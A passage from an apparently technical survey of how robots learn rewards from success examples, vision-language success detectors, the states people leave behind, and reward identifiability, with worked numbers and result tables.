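where p is short for p(e = 1 | s, a) and s′ is the next state. Either the event happens now, or it doesn't happen now and may still happen later. Here exp Q is the probability that the event happens at this step or a later one, and V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da combines the available actions. For the attempt that presses the part home, the last step gives 0.9, the step before it gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and the first gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.919.

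In this equation, each step is an independent chance of success. If the part stays on the lip for ten steps at 0.4 each, the ANY probability rises to 0.994. That is correct if 0.4 describes real randomness, like the roll of a die. But if it reflects uncertainty about whether a part on the lip counts as seated, staying there for ten steps shouldn't raise the probability.

To compare the queries on their own, Fu and colleagues wrote an event probability by hand that falls with distance from a target, and had a simulated arm throw a block at the target. The block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL, while its average distance over the attempt was about the same, at 0.61 and 0.59. The closest distances varied by about 0.2 across five runs, so the difference is only suggestive. It is in the expected direction, because ALL penalises every step that the block spends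 away from the target, while ANY only requires the block to get close once.

When nobody can write the event probability by hand, VICE learns it in a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to separate the user's success examples from these records.
3. Improve the policy for the chosen query, using the new event probabilities.
4. Go back to step 1.

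If the policy discovers that a part on the lip scores well, many of the negative examples in the next round will be pictures of parts on the lip, and their score will fall. Engineers don't have to imagine these near misses because the robot produces them when it exploits the scoring.

The loop also creates a difficulty. Once the robot starts to seat parts properly, pictures of seated parts appear in both sets. If the sets matched exactly, an ordinary classifier could do no better than output 0.5 for everything. Fu and colleagues therefore give the classifier a fixed form,

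D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / [ p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s) ],

and use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which works out as log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). Since the formula already contains the policy's own action probability, the network only has to learn the part that belongs to the event. The separation is approximate, because it ignores how the states that the robot visits change as the policy changes.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the ALL case. If the event happens at every step of a demonstration, the probability of a path is proportional to the product of its event probabilities, which is the exponential of its total reward. This is the maximum entropy model from the previous section, and it has the same bias toward lucky outcomes, which Fu and colleagues correct in a second derivation. Under ALL, every step of the expert's behaviour is a positive example, so the user has to supply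 full demonstrations, while AT and ANY require only states in which the event happened.

Fu and colleagues tested the learned version on three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, making a four-legged "ant" crawl to a goal, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. They compared it with a fixed classifier, whose negative examples came from a random policy, and with a learner that received a true reward of 1 inside the goal area and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs.

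| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True 0-or-1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, and with the fixed classifier it finished either barely closer or farther away. On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than training on the true reward. The true reward stays at zero until the robot first reaches the goal area by chance, while the learned probability rises earlier and guides it there. The choice of query made little difference here.

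These results required 500 success states for the ant, 1,000 images for the maze and 10,000 for the pusher. A simulator can generate 10,000 images of a finished task, but a person probably won't take that many photographs.

### Predicting later success directly

VICE learns the probabilities of events and then needs a separate reinforcement learning step to find the actions that lead to them. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines the two. Its method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a single classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the robot will be in a successful state at a random future time if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. That time is Δ steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^Δ. Staying in a successful state therefore counts for more than passing through one, unlike under VICE's ANY query.

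The user supplies success examples s*, and the robot's experience supplies transitions from (s, a) to s′. Training maximises

(1 − γ) E[ log C(s*, a) ] + E[ γ w log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ],

where the weight w is the classifier's own prediction for the next step, written as odds:

w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)), averaged over the policy's next action a′.

The term with s* pushes C towards 1 on the user's examples. The term log(1 − C(s, a)) pushes C towards 0 on everything in the robot's experience. The term with w pushes C back up wherever the next step looks likely to lead to success. Using one prediction to train another in this way is called bootstrapping.

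Suppose γ = 0.9 and the classifier outputs 0.2 for the next step, so w = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The classifier's output for the current step, C, is then trained towards 1 with weight 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and towards 0 with weight 1. These balance at C = 0.225/1.225 ≈ 0.18, where the odds are 0.225, or 0.9 times the odds at the next step. Over many updates, the signal from the success examples spreads backwards through the robot's experience, multiplied by γ at each step.

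In general, the best classifier satisfies

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γ E[ C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)) ].

This is a Bellman equation in which (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) takes the place of the reward, although the algorithm never computes that quantity. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the updates converge when the states and actions fit in a finite table. The loss omits one unknown constant, the overall frequency of success. Omitting it scales all the odds equally, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, but it is one reason not to read the outputs as literal probabilities. Another is that the trained classifiers were poorly calibrated in practice.

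Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, giving each method 200 success examples per task. The other methods included VICE, which they describe as AIRL applied to success examples, and DAC, a later variant of AIRL that reuses old experience. RCE did best on all seven tasks and was the only method to make any progress on picking an object out of a bin and on hammering a nail. The next best method was SQIL, an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else. It made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

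RCE often needed fewer than 200 examples. It did about as well with 20 examples on a pushing task and with one on a drawer-opening task. But it failed when given states drawn at random from expert demonstrations instead of success examples. Most states in a demonstration come before the task is done, so treating them all as successes gives the classifier the wrong goal.

The success examples in these experiments also showed the robot where its hand should be, in addition to the finished task. For closing a box, the simulator put the lid on the box and the lid's handle inside the gripper. For opening a drawer, it put the gripper against the drawer handle. A user who seats a part by hand and steps back would not give the robot this information. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried camera images in place of exact positions on these seven tasks, RCE and all the other methods failed, although RCE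 did learn three simpler tasks from images.

### What success examples leave open

Suppose a user tidies objects onto two shelves and gives the robot 100 success examples, 80 on the upper shelf and 20 on the lower. The upper shelf might be the better place, or the user might just have tried it more often. The same examples could come from 80 attempts at the upper shelf and 40 at the lower, with success rates of 100 and 50 per cent, or from 160 attempts at the upper and 20 at the lower, with rates of 50 and 100 per cent.

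Eysenbach and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

p(e = 1 | s) = [ p_U(s | e = 1) / p_U(s) ] × p_U(e = 1).

Here p_U(s | e = 1) is how often s appears among the success examples, and p_U(s) is how often the user visited s, successfully or not. The robot doesn't see p_U(s), and more success examples don't help it estimate p_U(s), so any method that learns from success examples has to assume something about it.

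RCE assumes that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's experience. Earlier methods, including VICE, need a similar assumption but do not state it. Eysenbach and colleagues show how it can fail with a cleaning task in which a person usually puts objects on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly handles shelves near the ground. If the high shelf appears in 80 per cent of the examples but only 10 per cent of the robot's experience, the ratio of the two shares is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If a low shelf appears in 20 per cent of the examples and 40 per cent of the experience, the ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. RCE therefore treats the high shelf as 16 times as likely to count as success, and the robot struggles to reach it, although the person may have used it more often only because they were taller.

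Asking the user to label states the robot has reached would supply some of the missing information. Without that, Eysenbach and colleagues propose preparing for the worst case. The robot chooses its policy π, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the p_U(s) that makes the policy look as bad as possible:

max over π, min over p_U of Σ_s p^π(s) p_U(s | e = 1) / p_U(s),

where p^π(s) is how often the policy visits s. The adversary's best choice is to make p_U(s) proportional to √( p^π(s) p_U(s | e = 1) ), which lowers the credit for success states that the robot visits often. Substituting this back leaves the robot to maximise

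( Σ_s √( p^π(s) p_U(s | e = 1) ) )².

This score is highest when the policy visits states in the same proportions as the examples. With the 80/20 examples, if the robot could spend all its time at the shelves, it would score 0.8 by using only the high shelf, 0.2 by using only the low one, 0.9 by splitting its time evenly, and 1 by splitting it 80 to 20.

This solution protects the robot against mislabelled examples because it never relies on just one kind of success. However, it doesn't identify which shelf the user prefers, and it sends the robot to the high shelf 80 per cent of the time even if the low one would work just as well and is far easier to reach.

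RCE can approach the same behaviour without explicitly solving the worst-case problem. In a small navigation test with two clusters of success examples, a policy trained on a fixed, uniform set of transitions went to the nearer cluster. When the algorithm kept collecting new data with its current policy, the robot ended up visiting both, because each visit to the nearer cluster added transitions that lower that cluster's score. But the supporting theorem is weak because it assumes that some policy can spend every moment in a success state.

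### Treating the last state of a demonstration as a success

When a user supplies demonstrations but no separate success examples, engineers commonly use the last state of each demonstration as a success example. For the hammer and door tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues drew their success examples from the last 50 observations of each demonstration. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the top score to every demonstration it takes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot recordings. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels the last frame of each expert demonstration 1 for success and every earlier frame 0.

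The convention of treating the last frame as a success fails most obviously when the demonstration itself failed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) drew on two collections of recordings, labelled by outcome, of people operating robots by remote control. In one, operators had rated 838 of 12,471 attempts as failures, or about 7 per cent. In the other, which covers precise assembly work, 516 of 4,551 recorded actions had failed, or 11 per cent. A learner that followed the convention would count all of these as successes.

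Labelling only the last frame as a success also causes problems when the recording continues after the task is finished. If the user seats the part at frame 80 and stops recording at frame 100, the last 21 frames look nearly identical, but 20 of them are labelled as negatives. A plain classifier would learn from these labels that a seated part has about a 5 per cent chance of being finished. Liang and colleagues found that recordings in some datasets do continue after the operator finishes, so they checked ten recordings from each source to estimate where the task ends, and they give the rare positive labels more weight.

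Lee and colleagues make examples of unfinished tasks by cutting successful videos short. If the user finished early, the shortened video may still show a finished task, so they use another model to check each shortened video and discard those whose score doesn't match what the video shows.

Some goals, such as wiping the slot before inserting the part, cannot be seen in the final state. If the user's recording ends with the arm back in its resting position, a classifier may also treat that position as part of the goal. This problem would not arise if the recording stopped when the part clicked in.

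### Success detectors built on vision-language models

A classifier trained on pictures of one slot does not work for other tasks. Vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text, can avoid retraining for each task. The user describes the task in a sentence, and the model judges whether a video shows it being done. Engineers call such a model a success detector if it reports whether the task succeeded and a reward model if its score is used to train a policy. Many models can do both.

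A written instruction replaces the user's success examples, but the model still trains mostly on successes because robot datasets contain few failures, so negatives again have to be chosen. Lee and colleagues keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure for "clean the pot" and a partial success for "put the pepper on the shelf". They also use shortened videos. Their RoboReward models score attempts from 1 to 5. Without the altered instructions and shortened videos, the smaller model's average error on their test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

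That test set contains 2,831 robot attempts whose scores a person has checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. Lee and colleagues then used these scores to train a real robot arm. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
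|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Liang and colleagues' model, Robometer, also learns from failed attempts that nobody has scored. It predicts which of two videos shows the task done better, as well as predicting progress and success. On 100 attempts in new scenes, 70 of them failures, its F1 score for detecting failures was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model. When used as the reward for a real robot arm, it raised the success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent, while the smaller RoboReward model reached 55 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to failures that the learner counts as successes. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

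#### How accurate they are on other people's robots

Results on a developer's own test set don't necessarily carry over to other data. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.62, lower than the general model it was built from, which scored 0.68. Yet on Lee and colleagues' own test set, the training had reduced the error of a model of that size from 0.89 to 0.67. All five specialised failure detectors did worse than the models they were built from, though two were only slightly worse.

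*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) found a similar limit with newer models. RoboJev is a success detector trained on 52,598 robot attempts. The table gives balanced accuracy on a robot in RoboJev's training data and on labs and robots that were not in it.

| Detector | Familiar robot | Unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Its starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
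| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% |

RoboJev's extra training helped on the familiar robot but made no clear difference elsewhere. The GPT and Claude models, which had no special training for either set, also scored lower on the videos from the unseen labs, by about as much as RoboJev did. Those videos must therefore be harder to judge, as well as unfamiliar to RoboJev. The comparison isn't exact, because RoboJev and its starting model saw ten frames from the main camera and the GPT and Claude models saw four.

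The last frame alone is weaker evidence of success than the whole attempt. Chen measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. On the unseen labs and robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.89 with its usual frames and 0.78 with only the final image from each camera.

#### Which failures they accept

A detector can be accurate on average yet accept nearly every failure of a particular kind. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to score a simulated robot's attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The AUROC was 0.85 for distinguishing successes from all failures, but 0.54, barely better than guessing, for distinguishing successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

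The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC (all failures) = λ × AUROC (wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. Here λ was about 0.17, so the AUROC for the other failures must have been about 0.91. Most of those were attempts in which the robot got almost nothing done, and they are easy to reject. In another set of attempts at the same task, Robometer's usual success test accepted 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer attempts and only 73 per cent of the real successes. Policies trained on its scores learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

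Luo and colleagues found the same effect on policies with the larger RoboReward model. Robometer and RoboReward had both trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, which should have taught them to reject the wrong object. But two drawers in one cabinet differ only in position, which may be a much finer distinction than the mismatched instructions usually required.

Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors also do poorly when the outcome depends on whether two things are touching or fully joined, though they do well when it is obvious from which object moved. On precise assembly, the 13 detectors averaged 0.52 and the best scored 0.60. Seating a part in a slot is one such task, and a seated part may differ from an almost seated one by only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score from 0.77 to 0.80, but on assembly it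 still reached only 0.59.

When the picture was unclear, the detectors tended to accept the attempt as successful. One of the 14 sources consists of 30 staged failures in a kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of them, or 17 in a rerun with more deterministic settings, and the larger RoboReward model detected none. In one of these videos, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, reported that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. More reasoning did not seem to fix the problem, since Gemma's reasoning was longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

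Two other teams report the same leniency. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) reduces false acceptances by counting an attempt as a success only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. However, RoboJev's probabilities were often too low on unseen labs and robots.

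Some videos do not contain enough information for anyone to judge whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and that person could not tell in 65 of them. On the other 135, RoboJev and the GPT and Claude models were right 93 to 94 per cent of the time. A detector that supplies a robot's reward also has to score unclear videos like the 65 that these figures leave out.

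## Inferring what a person wants from the state they left behind

Success examples still require the user to pick out states in which the task is done. Often the robot has no such examples and sees only a room as someone left it. The room is still evidence of what that person wants, because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves and try not to damage things they value. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses this idea in a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The method is most useful for wishes that people forget to mention. For example, someone who sends a robot to the far door probably won't add that it should leave the vase standing.

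### The intact vase

Suppose an intact vase stands on the shortest route through a room, and a person has just crossed the room. An indifferent person would have broken the vase with probability 0.8, and a careful one with probability 0.05. If the robot starts from even odds, the intact vase raises the probability that the person is careful to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

If the person had no time to cross the room, the vase would be intact either way, so the probability stays at 0.5. If the person crossed three times, with the same risk each time, the comparison is 0.95³ against 0.20³ and the probability rises to 0.99, even though the vase looks identical in all three cases.

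The robot usually doesn't know which case it is in, so it has to average over them. If one crossing and no crossing are equally likely, a careful person leaves the vase intact with probability 0.975 and an indifferent one with probability 0.60. Given an intact vase, the probability that the person is careful is then only 0.62.

RLSP does the same calculation for every reward function and every possible history. Suppose the person acted for T steps, starting in state s₀, and the robot observes only the final state s_T. The reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s), and the person is Boltzmann-rational. The likelihood of the observed state is

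P(s_T | θ) = Σ P(s₀) Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where the sum runs over all starting states, actions and intermediate states that end in s_T. A history that ends with a broken vase adds nothing. Reward functions that make people careful put more of their probability on the remaining histories, so they score higher. A carpet in the same room looks the same whether the person likes walking on it or not, so its condition says almost nothing about that preference.

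### Finding the reward in a small world

RLSP looks for the weights θ that make the observed state most likely. It climbs the gradient

∇ log P(s_T | θ) = Σ_τ P(τ | s_T, θ) ∇ log P(τ | θ).

Each history τ contributes what it would as a recorded demonstration, weighted by the probability of τ given the observed state and the current θ.

The contribution of one history is a sum over its actions of

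g_t(s, a) = f(s) + E[ F_{t+1}(s′) ] − F_t(s),

where F_t(s) is the total of each feature that the model expects from state s until the end of the period. The formula compares what an action leads to with what the model expected before it. Suppose walking straight on breaks the vase, going around it doesn't, and the current weights give the straight route a probability of 0.8. If a broken vase counts once, the model expects 0.8 broken vases before the choice and none after the person turns to go around, so g = −0.8. Every history that fits the intact vase includes that turn, so the weight on broken vases falls. As with the casing that the user never scraped, it would fall indefinitely, so Shah and colleagues add a prior that favours small weights.

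Listing the histories is hopeless for all but the shortest periods. With five possible actions, 20 steps allow about 95 trillion action sequences. RLSP instead moves forward through time and keeps two quantities for each state: the probability p_t(s) of being there at step t, and the sum G_t(s) of the contributions of all histories that lead there, weighted by their probabilities. The next step's values follow from the current ones:

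p_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} p_t(s) π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

G_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [ p_t(s) g_t(s, a) + G_t(s) ].

At the end, the gradient is G_T(s_T) / p_T(s_T). The computation now grows only linearly with the length of the period, but it still requires listing every state, which limits the method to small environments.

### Tests in five simulated rooms

A robot that maximised the inferred reward alone would usually do nothing, because the method assumes that the person was working towards the state the robot sees. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a later dissertation, calls this a "status quo bias". For their tests, Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to an instruction:

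R_final = R_inferred + λ R_instruction,

where λ sets how much the instruction counts.

Shah and colleagues built five small grid worlds in which the instruction leaves out something the person, Alice, cares about. In most of them, the robot has to reach a purple door. They compared RLSP with following the instruction alone and with two penalties for side effects. One penalises any change in the features of the room. The other, relative reachability, penalises making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. They tuned the trade-off for every method, and at this stage they gave RLSP the state Alice had started from. The table shows which methods made the robot behave as Alice wanted.

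| Test | Instruction only | Penalise change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, instruction covers it | Yes | Only if weak | Only if weak | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, instruction omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
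| Vase away from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train on purpose, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because assuming a preference about it didn't help explain what the robot saw.

In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started. RLSP inferred a reward for apples in the basket, and the robot continued the harvest without being told to. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

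In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted a running train and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences explain the scene almost equally well. The robot still correctly put the spare battery in the train. The same inference would be harmful in a house where Alice was saving batteries for a torch.

The failure in the last row follows from the likelihood. The vase was far from Alice's shortest route, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot walked through it on the way to its own goal. The two penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did.

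### Simulating the past in a large world

A robot with many joints has far too many states to list. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, describe a version called Deep RLSP, which samples likely histories by working backwards from the observed state. It needs three learned models:

- An *inverse policy*, π⁻¹(a_t | s_{t+1}), predicts which action led to a given state.
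- An *inverse dynamics model*, P⁻¹(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t), predicts the state in which the person took that action.
- A *feature encoder* compresses each state into a short list of numbers φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of these.

Alternating between the first two models produces a history of any length. The encoder and the inverse dynamics model learn from recordings of the simulated robot moving at random, so this part needs no human data. The inverse policy learns from recordings of the current policy, and training then repeats three steps:

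1. Simulate backwards from the observed state to get possible histories.
2. Run the current policy forwards and record what it does.
3. Adjust the reward weights as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the backward runs in place of demonstrations, and retrain the policy.

Once the two sets of runs match, the policy tends to behave in the ways that could have produced the observed state.

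The first tests used two simulated robots, the running Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Lindner and Shah trained policies to move them forward using the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP a single state from the resulting motion. Both robots learned to move forward, though not as well as when trained on the true reward. An earlier method that asks people which of two video clips is better needed 750 comparisons to teach Cheetah to run. However, a single state includes the speed of every joint as well as its position, so a state captured in mid-stride already shows that the robot is moving forward.

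Lindner and Shah then tried skills that are hard to describe with a reward. They gave Deep RLSP one state from a policy that balances Cheetah on its front leg, which an unsupervised skill-discovery algorithm had produced. Few histories end in that position, so the state should be strong evidence. The learned policy got the general posture right but wasn't very good at balancing, and its head sometimes touched the ground. There was no true reward for balancing, so this assessment comes from watching videos.

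In all of these tests, the "human" who produced the state and the "robot" that learned from it had the same body, so Deep RLSP could use the policy it inferred for the human as the robot's own. A household robot's body would differ from the human's, so it could not reuse the policy and would have to transfer the reward. Lindner and Shah also expect that their simple way of learning features and inverse models won't work for real robots.

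### What the robot has to know about the past

In the five rooms, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP Alice's starting state. When they repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely, the robot still succeeded in all the tests it had passed before. The inferred penalty for a broken vase became smaller, as in the 0.62 calculation, because Alice had no chance to break it in some of the histories now considered. But the uncertainty helped with the vase away from her route. Alice might now have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so its survival became evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot avoided it. Uncertainty also removed a small, mistaken reward for carpets, which RLSP had inferred because most routes from the known starting point happened to cross one.

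The length of time that RLSP assumes Alice was acting matters more. If it assumes that she took only one or two actions, almost any goal fits and it learns little. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates how much Alice wanted the things she was working for. Two apples collected in 10 steps suggest that she wanted apples, but if RLSP assumes she had 100 steps, it infers that she hardly cared about them. In the worst cases, the robot did about as well as if it had followed only the instruction. Shah and colleagues warn that RLSP may tolerate errors in the assumed length only because their test environments are small and nobody in them makes long plans.

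RLSP also assumes that the period ended when the robot arrived. A robot that enters a kitchen while someone is unpacking the shopping might infer that the person likes to keep food on the counter. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop both the fixed period and the assumption that the person has finished. Their method infers which goal g a person is pursuing from a snapshot x taken at any point on the way:

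P(x | g) = Σ P(path | g) / |path|,

where the sum covers paths of every length that pass through x, and |path| is the number of states on the path. The division is there because the snapshot could equally well show any of those states.

The method samples the later part of the path forwards from x and the earlier part backwards, so every sample passes through x. In a grid of 49 squares, Chandra and colleagues used 10 samples to get results comparable to those of an earlier method that had simulated over 300,000 complete paths for each goal. In a harder test, someone spelling a word with letter blocks had to leave before finishing. The method's probabilities were still rough with 10 samples, differing from the 1,000-sample answer by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but simulating 10 complete paths gave a difference of 0.99.

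In three experiments with 200 participants each, the method's inferences correlated strongly with participants' guesses. As in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, this measures whether the inferences agree with those of observers, not whether they are correct. The method also needs a list of possible goals, and each goal must be a single target state. It could therefore infer that someone is heading for the door, but not that they would rather keep the vase intact.

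Both versions of RLSP depend on knowing how the world behaves when nobody intervenes. Without the dynamics, a robot can't tell which features of a room a person produced. If it doesn't model bananas turning brown by themselves, a bowl of brown bananas looks like somebody's choice. Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the exact dynamics and chose the features by hand. A robot would have to learn the dynamics from another source, because one state doesn't show how anything changes.

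Even with a perfect model of the world, RLSP would learn nothing about things that people value but had no part in producing. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but their actions don't explain its presence.

Objects that people placed by hand are a more favourable case. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 online workers to arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges and other storage spaces, six times each. They then removed some objects from an arrangement and tested whether a model could put them back where that person had put them. A model given only the objects still in place got 37 per cent right, and 31 per cent in kinds of space that were not in its training data. The best model, which was also given the person's five other arrangements, reached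 59 per cent. Unlike the weaker model, it used GPT-4, so the extra arrangements may explain only part of the difference.

Some of the remaining errors occur when a person has no single preferred place for an object. One worker put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, and a single scene can't show that several shelves are acceptable. The best model also mistook accidental placements for preferences, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. Repeated evidence is easier to get on a computer, where files accumulate over months. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, includes questions that require an agent to combine these files, for example to infer a user's photo-editing preferences from an email thread with annotated pictures.

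## What behaviour leaves undecided, and wrong models of the teacher

A goal inferred from behaviour can be wrong for two reasons. Several goals may fit everything the person did, as with the unknown visiting habits behind a set of success examples, and more evidence of the same kind won't show which is right. The learner's model of the person may also be false, for example if it assumes that a user who scraped the casing could have avoided it when they couldn't. Each new recording then makes the learner more confident in the wrong goal.

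### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Any constant reward, including zero, makes every policy optimal. If every action earns c, every policy collects c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Other rewards keep the real goal but move the payment to a different moment. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is a function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If attempts can end, Φ has to be 0 in the states where they end.) The total discounted reward of every path from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same.

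The resulting reward can look nothing like the original. Suppose the arm has three possible states: at the start, hovering over the slot, and finished with the part seated. At each step it can wait or move one stage, the true reward is 1 for seating the part, and γ = 0.9. If we set Φ = 10 for hovering and 0 elsewhere, the new reward is 9 for moving into the hovering position, −1 for each step spent waiting there, and −9 for seating the part. A robot that plans with this reward still seats the part, because doing so totals 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, exactly as before, while hovering forever totals 0. But anyone reading the individual rewards would conclude that the user dislikes seated parts.

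In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what stays undecided when the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of the person. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. For example, if a push seats the part 80 per cent of the time and drops it otherwise, a reward of 1 for seating and 0 for dropping averages 0.8 per push, and so does a reward of 0 for seating and 4 for dropping. The learner cannot distinguish these two rewards, however many times it watches the user push parts.

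A perfectly optimal person reveals less about their rewards than a noisy one. Their choice of A over B shows that A is better but not by how much, whereas if a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 88 per cent of the time, we can infer that A's reward is higher by about 2. An optimal person also never visits many of the states, and the rewards there could be almost anything, as long as they aren't high enough to make those states worth visiting.

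#### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, or as good as the learner assumes it was. The size of the set matters less than whether its rewards imply different actions in the robot's next task. Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless for a given use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same answer for that use. Reward shaping and redistribution meet this condition when the robot plans in the environment where the person acted. A constant reward does not meet it, because every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward.

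The same ambiguities can become harmful when the dynamics change. If the robot gets a better gripper that seats the part 95 per cent of the time, the true reward averages 0.95 per push, but the reward of 4 for dropping averages only 0.2. A robot using the dropping reward would therefore prefer the clumsy gripper. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever an action's new dynamics differ from the old, for any average value there is a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value under the new dynamics.

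That result holds only if the reward can depend on where an action leads. If only the current state can earn reward, redistribution is impossible. Recording people under several different dynamics also narrows the set of possible rewards, and so can other kinds of evidence. For example, if people compare short stretches of behaviour, down to single steps, and their mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step.

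### Several teachers, none of them optimal

Most definitions of the feasible set start from one optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without one. They describe each demonstrator k by d_k(s, a), the share of discounted time spent taking action a in state s, so that r·d_k is the demonstrator's average reward. They scale the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Someone also has to declare a bound ε_k on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible average. The feasible set is then

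{ r : max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k },

where the maximum covers every policy the environment allows. Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink. A new one is sure to shrink it if

ε_new < α / |Z|,

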